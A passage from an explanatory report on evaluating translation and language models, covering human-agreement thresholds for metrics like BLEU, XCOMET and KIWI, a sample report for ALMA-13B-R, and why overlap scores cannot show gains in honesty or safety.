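Here x is the difference in score, f(x) is the estimated agreement with people, φ₁ is the highest agreement the metric can reach, and φ₂ sets how quickly agreement approaches that limit. The published values for BLEU imply a φ₁ of about 0.88, so even when the BLEU difference is very large, people would disagree with the metric in roughly one case in eight.

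For 80 percent agreement, a gain has to be at least 1.24 points on XCOMET, 0.53 on KIWI-22 (the 2022 version of CometKiwi) or 2.34 on BLEU. Xu and colleagues add a row for KIWI-XXL to the same table, also with a threshold of 1.24. These percentages refer to decisions about whole systems, not to the share of sentences for which people would prefer the new model's translation.

A report should give the size of the gain as well as the result of a significance test. Kocmi and colleagues show that p-values shrink as a test set grows, while the score difference stays roughly constant. With enough sentences, a gain too small for people to notice can therefore be statistically significant.

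The thresholds are less certain for preference-trained models because almost none of the systems in the data were like current language models. How well a gain matches human judgement also depends heavily on how closely the two systems are related. A BLEU gain of 2 points matched human judgement about 90 percent of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55 percent of the time for unrelated systems.

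The higher figure should apply to a preference-trained model and its starting model because they are closely related, but it may not hold when training changes the wording as much as CPO did.

The choice of metric also needs regular review. Kocmi and colleagues recommended CometKiwi as the main metric because it agreed with people most often in their data, but in the 2025 WMT evaluation it did worse than a control that was given only the output.

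### A model report for ALMA-13B-R

Xu and colleagues produced ALMA-13B-R by training ALMA-13B-LoRA with CPO. The table compares its average gains with the thresholds. The agreement columns give the estimated share of cases in which people would agree with the metric, including when the model's score fell.

| Metric | Needed for 80% | Change out of English | Agreement | Change into English | Agreement |
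|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KIWI-XXL | 1.24 | +3.08 | 90–95% | +0.93 | 70–75% |
| XCOMET | 1.24 | +1.29 | 80–85% | +2.37 | 90–95% |
| KIWI-22 | 0.53 | +0.86 | 90–95% | +0.80 | 85–90% |
| COMET-22 | 0.56 | +0.74 | 85–90% | +0.62 | 80–85% |
| BLEURT | 1.07 | +1.02 | 75–80% | +0.83 | 70–75% |
| BLEU | 2.34 | −4.84 | over 85% | −0.37 | 50–55% |

All three reference-free metrics exceed their thresholds for translation out of English, but KIWI-XXL falls below its threshold for translation into English. BLEURT, the only learned metric in the table from outside the COMET family, is just below its threshold out of English and further below it into English. Xu and colleagues call the BLEURT improvements significant, but neither reaches the 80 percent standard they apply to the other metrics.

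The gains also differ widely between languages, which the averages don't show. KIWI-XXL rose by 2.76 points for Chinese to English but by only 0.24 to 0.78 for the other four directions into English. BLEURT rose by 2.11 for Chinese and by 0.21 to 1.11 for the others. People rated only the Chinese to English translations, so the human result may be better than it would have been for German, Czech, Icelandic or Russian.

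A short report that follows the procedure could read like this:

> CPO improved ALMA-13B-LoRA's translations from Chinese to English. Four bilingual raters each scored the original and CPO-trained models' translations of 100 sentences without knowing which model wrote them. The CPO-trained model scored higher on 37.5 percent of the 400 sentences and lower on 22.2 percent, with 40.3 percent tied. Counting ties as half a win, its win rate is 58 percent (95 percent interval 54 to 61). Only one person rated each sentence, so agreement between raters is unknown. The other nine directions were evaluated only with automatic metrics. KIWI-XXL and XCOMET rose on average, but they were also used to choose the training pairs. BLEURT, which was not used to choose them, rose by 1.02 points out of English and 0.83 into English, while BLEU fell by 4.84 and 0.37. The training pairs came from human, GPT-4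 and ALMA translations of FLORES-200, and the test references came from WMT. The share of human translations among the dispreferred answers, the human rating of the references and the length of the outputs are still to be added.

The original paper reports most of this information, along with the fine-tuned control and the full set of unfavourable BLEU scores. The three missing items would have made the fall in BLEU much easier to interpret. The interval accounts for the choice of sentences but not for the choice of raters, and four raters are too few to estimate how much another group's ratings would have differed.

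### The case for keeping BLEU and ROUGE

BLEU and ROUGE take very little compute and give the same result whenever the settings are the same. They also don't depend on a trained network that its owner may withdraw or replace. In an experiment by Chang and colleagues, BLEU predicted users' choices almost as well as a reward model when the references came from strong models. Neither of BLEU's two parts, n-gram precision and the brevity penalty, agreed well with users on its own.

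Metrics like BLEU are also good at detecting collapse. Xu and colleagues found that the untuned model LLaMA-2-13B scored 0.59 on BLEU for English to Russian, while its predecessor, LLaMA-1-13B, scored 18.46. Almost nothing in the LLaMA-2 output matched the references, perhaps because it was in the wrong language. The XCOMET scores were close, at 84.94 for LLaMA-2 and 86.32 for LLaMA-1, so a developer who used XCOMET alone could have missed the failure. It was visible in the KIWI-XXL scores, which were 38.53 for LLaMA-2 and 64.72 for LLaMA-1.

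Comparison with older work is a weaker reason to keep the scores. Different implementations give different values, and Kocmi and colleagues advise against using BLEU to compare unrelated systems. For Czech to English, the winner of the WMT competition scored 64.14 on BLEU and ALMA-13B-R scored 44.39, yet ALMA-13B-R scored 2.4 points higher on XCOMET. Xu and colleagues suspect that the winner had trained on text very similar to the test set. But the winner also scored higher on COMET-22, which uses the same references as BLEU, so it is unclear which system was better.

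A sensible compromise is to keep BLEU or ROUGE as a secondary score and read a sample of outputs whenever that score changes sharply. Yang and colleagues also recommend treating overlap metrics as secondary baselines for open-ended tasks.

### Honesty and safety

Overlap scores are not evidence that a model has become more honest or safer. Suppose the reference reply to a dangerous request is "I can't help with that". The reply "I can help with that" agrees to the request, but it shares four of its five words with the reference and has a single-word F1 of 0.8. "Sorry, but this is too dangerous" is a refusal, but it scores 0 because it shares no words with the reference.

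Measurements on real text show the same weakness. When Kim and colleagues added or removed a negation in the references, chrF fell by an average of 5.3 points. It fell by 13.0 when they scrambled or deleted letters in about 30 percent of the words, which left the meaning intact. chrF would therefore penalize a medical answer more for typing errors like these than for changing "do not take" to "take".

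Some papers report BLEU in experiments on safety. Zhu and colleagues, for example, report it under the heading "Harmlessness". On the larger of their two training sets, adding their method to DPO raised BLEU on the harmlessness data from 29.0 to 32.0 but lowered the reward model's score from 74.2 to 71.5. The reward model may be wrong, but the rise in BLEU is not evidence that the replies became less harmful.

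Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HPS*, report BLEU scores on HH-RLHF comparable to earlier methods and an average reward margin 89 percent higher. The margin is the gap in reward between the preferred answer and the closest dispreferred one. They interpret the larger margin as a sign of fewer harmful outputs. If they are right, BLEU did not detect the improvement. The margin is also indirect evidence, because it compares scores for given answers instead of counting how often the model writes something harmful.

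A report that claims improved safety needs to give the number of harmful answers the model produces on requests designed to elicit them, and the rate at which it refuses harmless requests. A report that claims improved honesty needs to check the model's statements, either with human reviewers or against reliable sources, and to check whether the model admits when it doesn't know. A general human preference test can't replace either check, since a rater who doesn't verify the facts may prefer a confident false answer to an admission of uncertainty.
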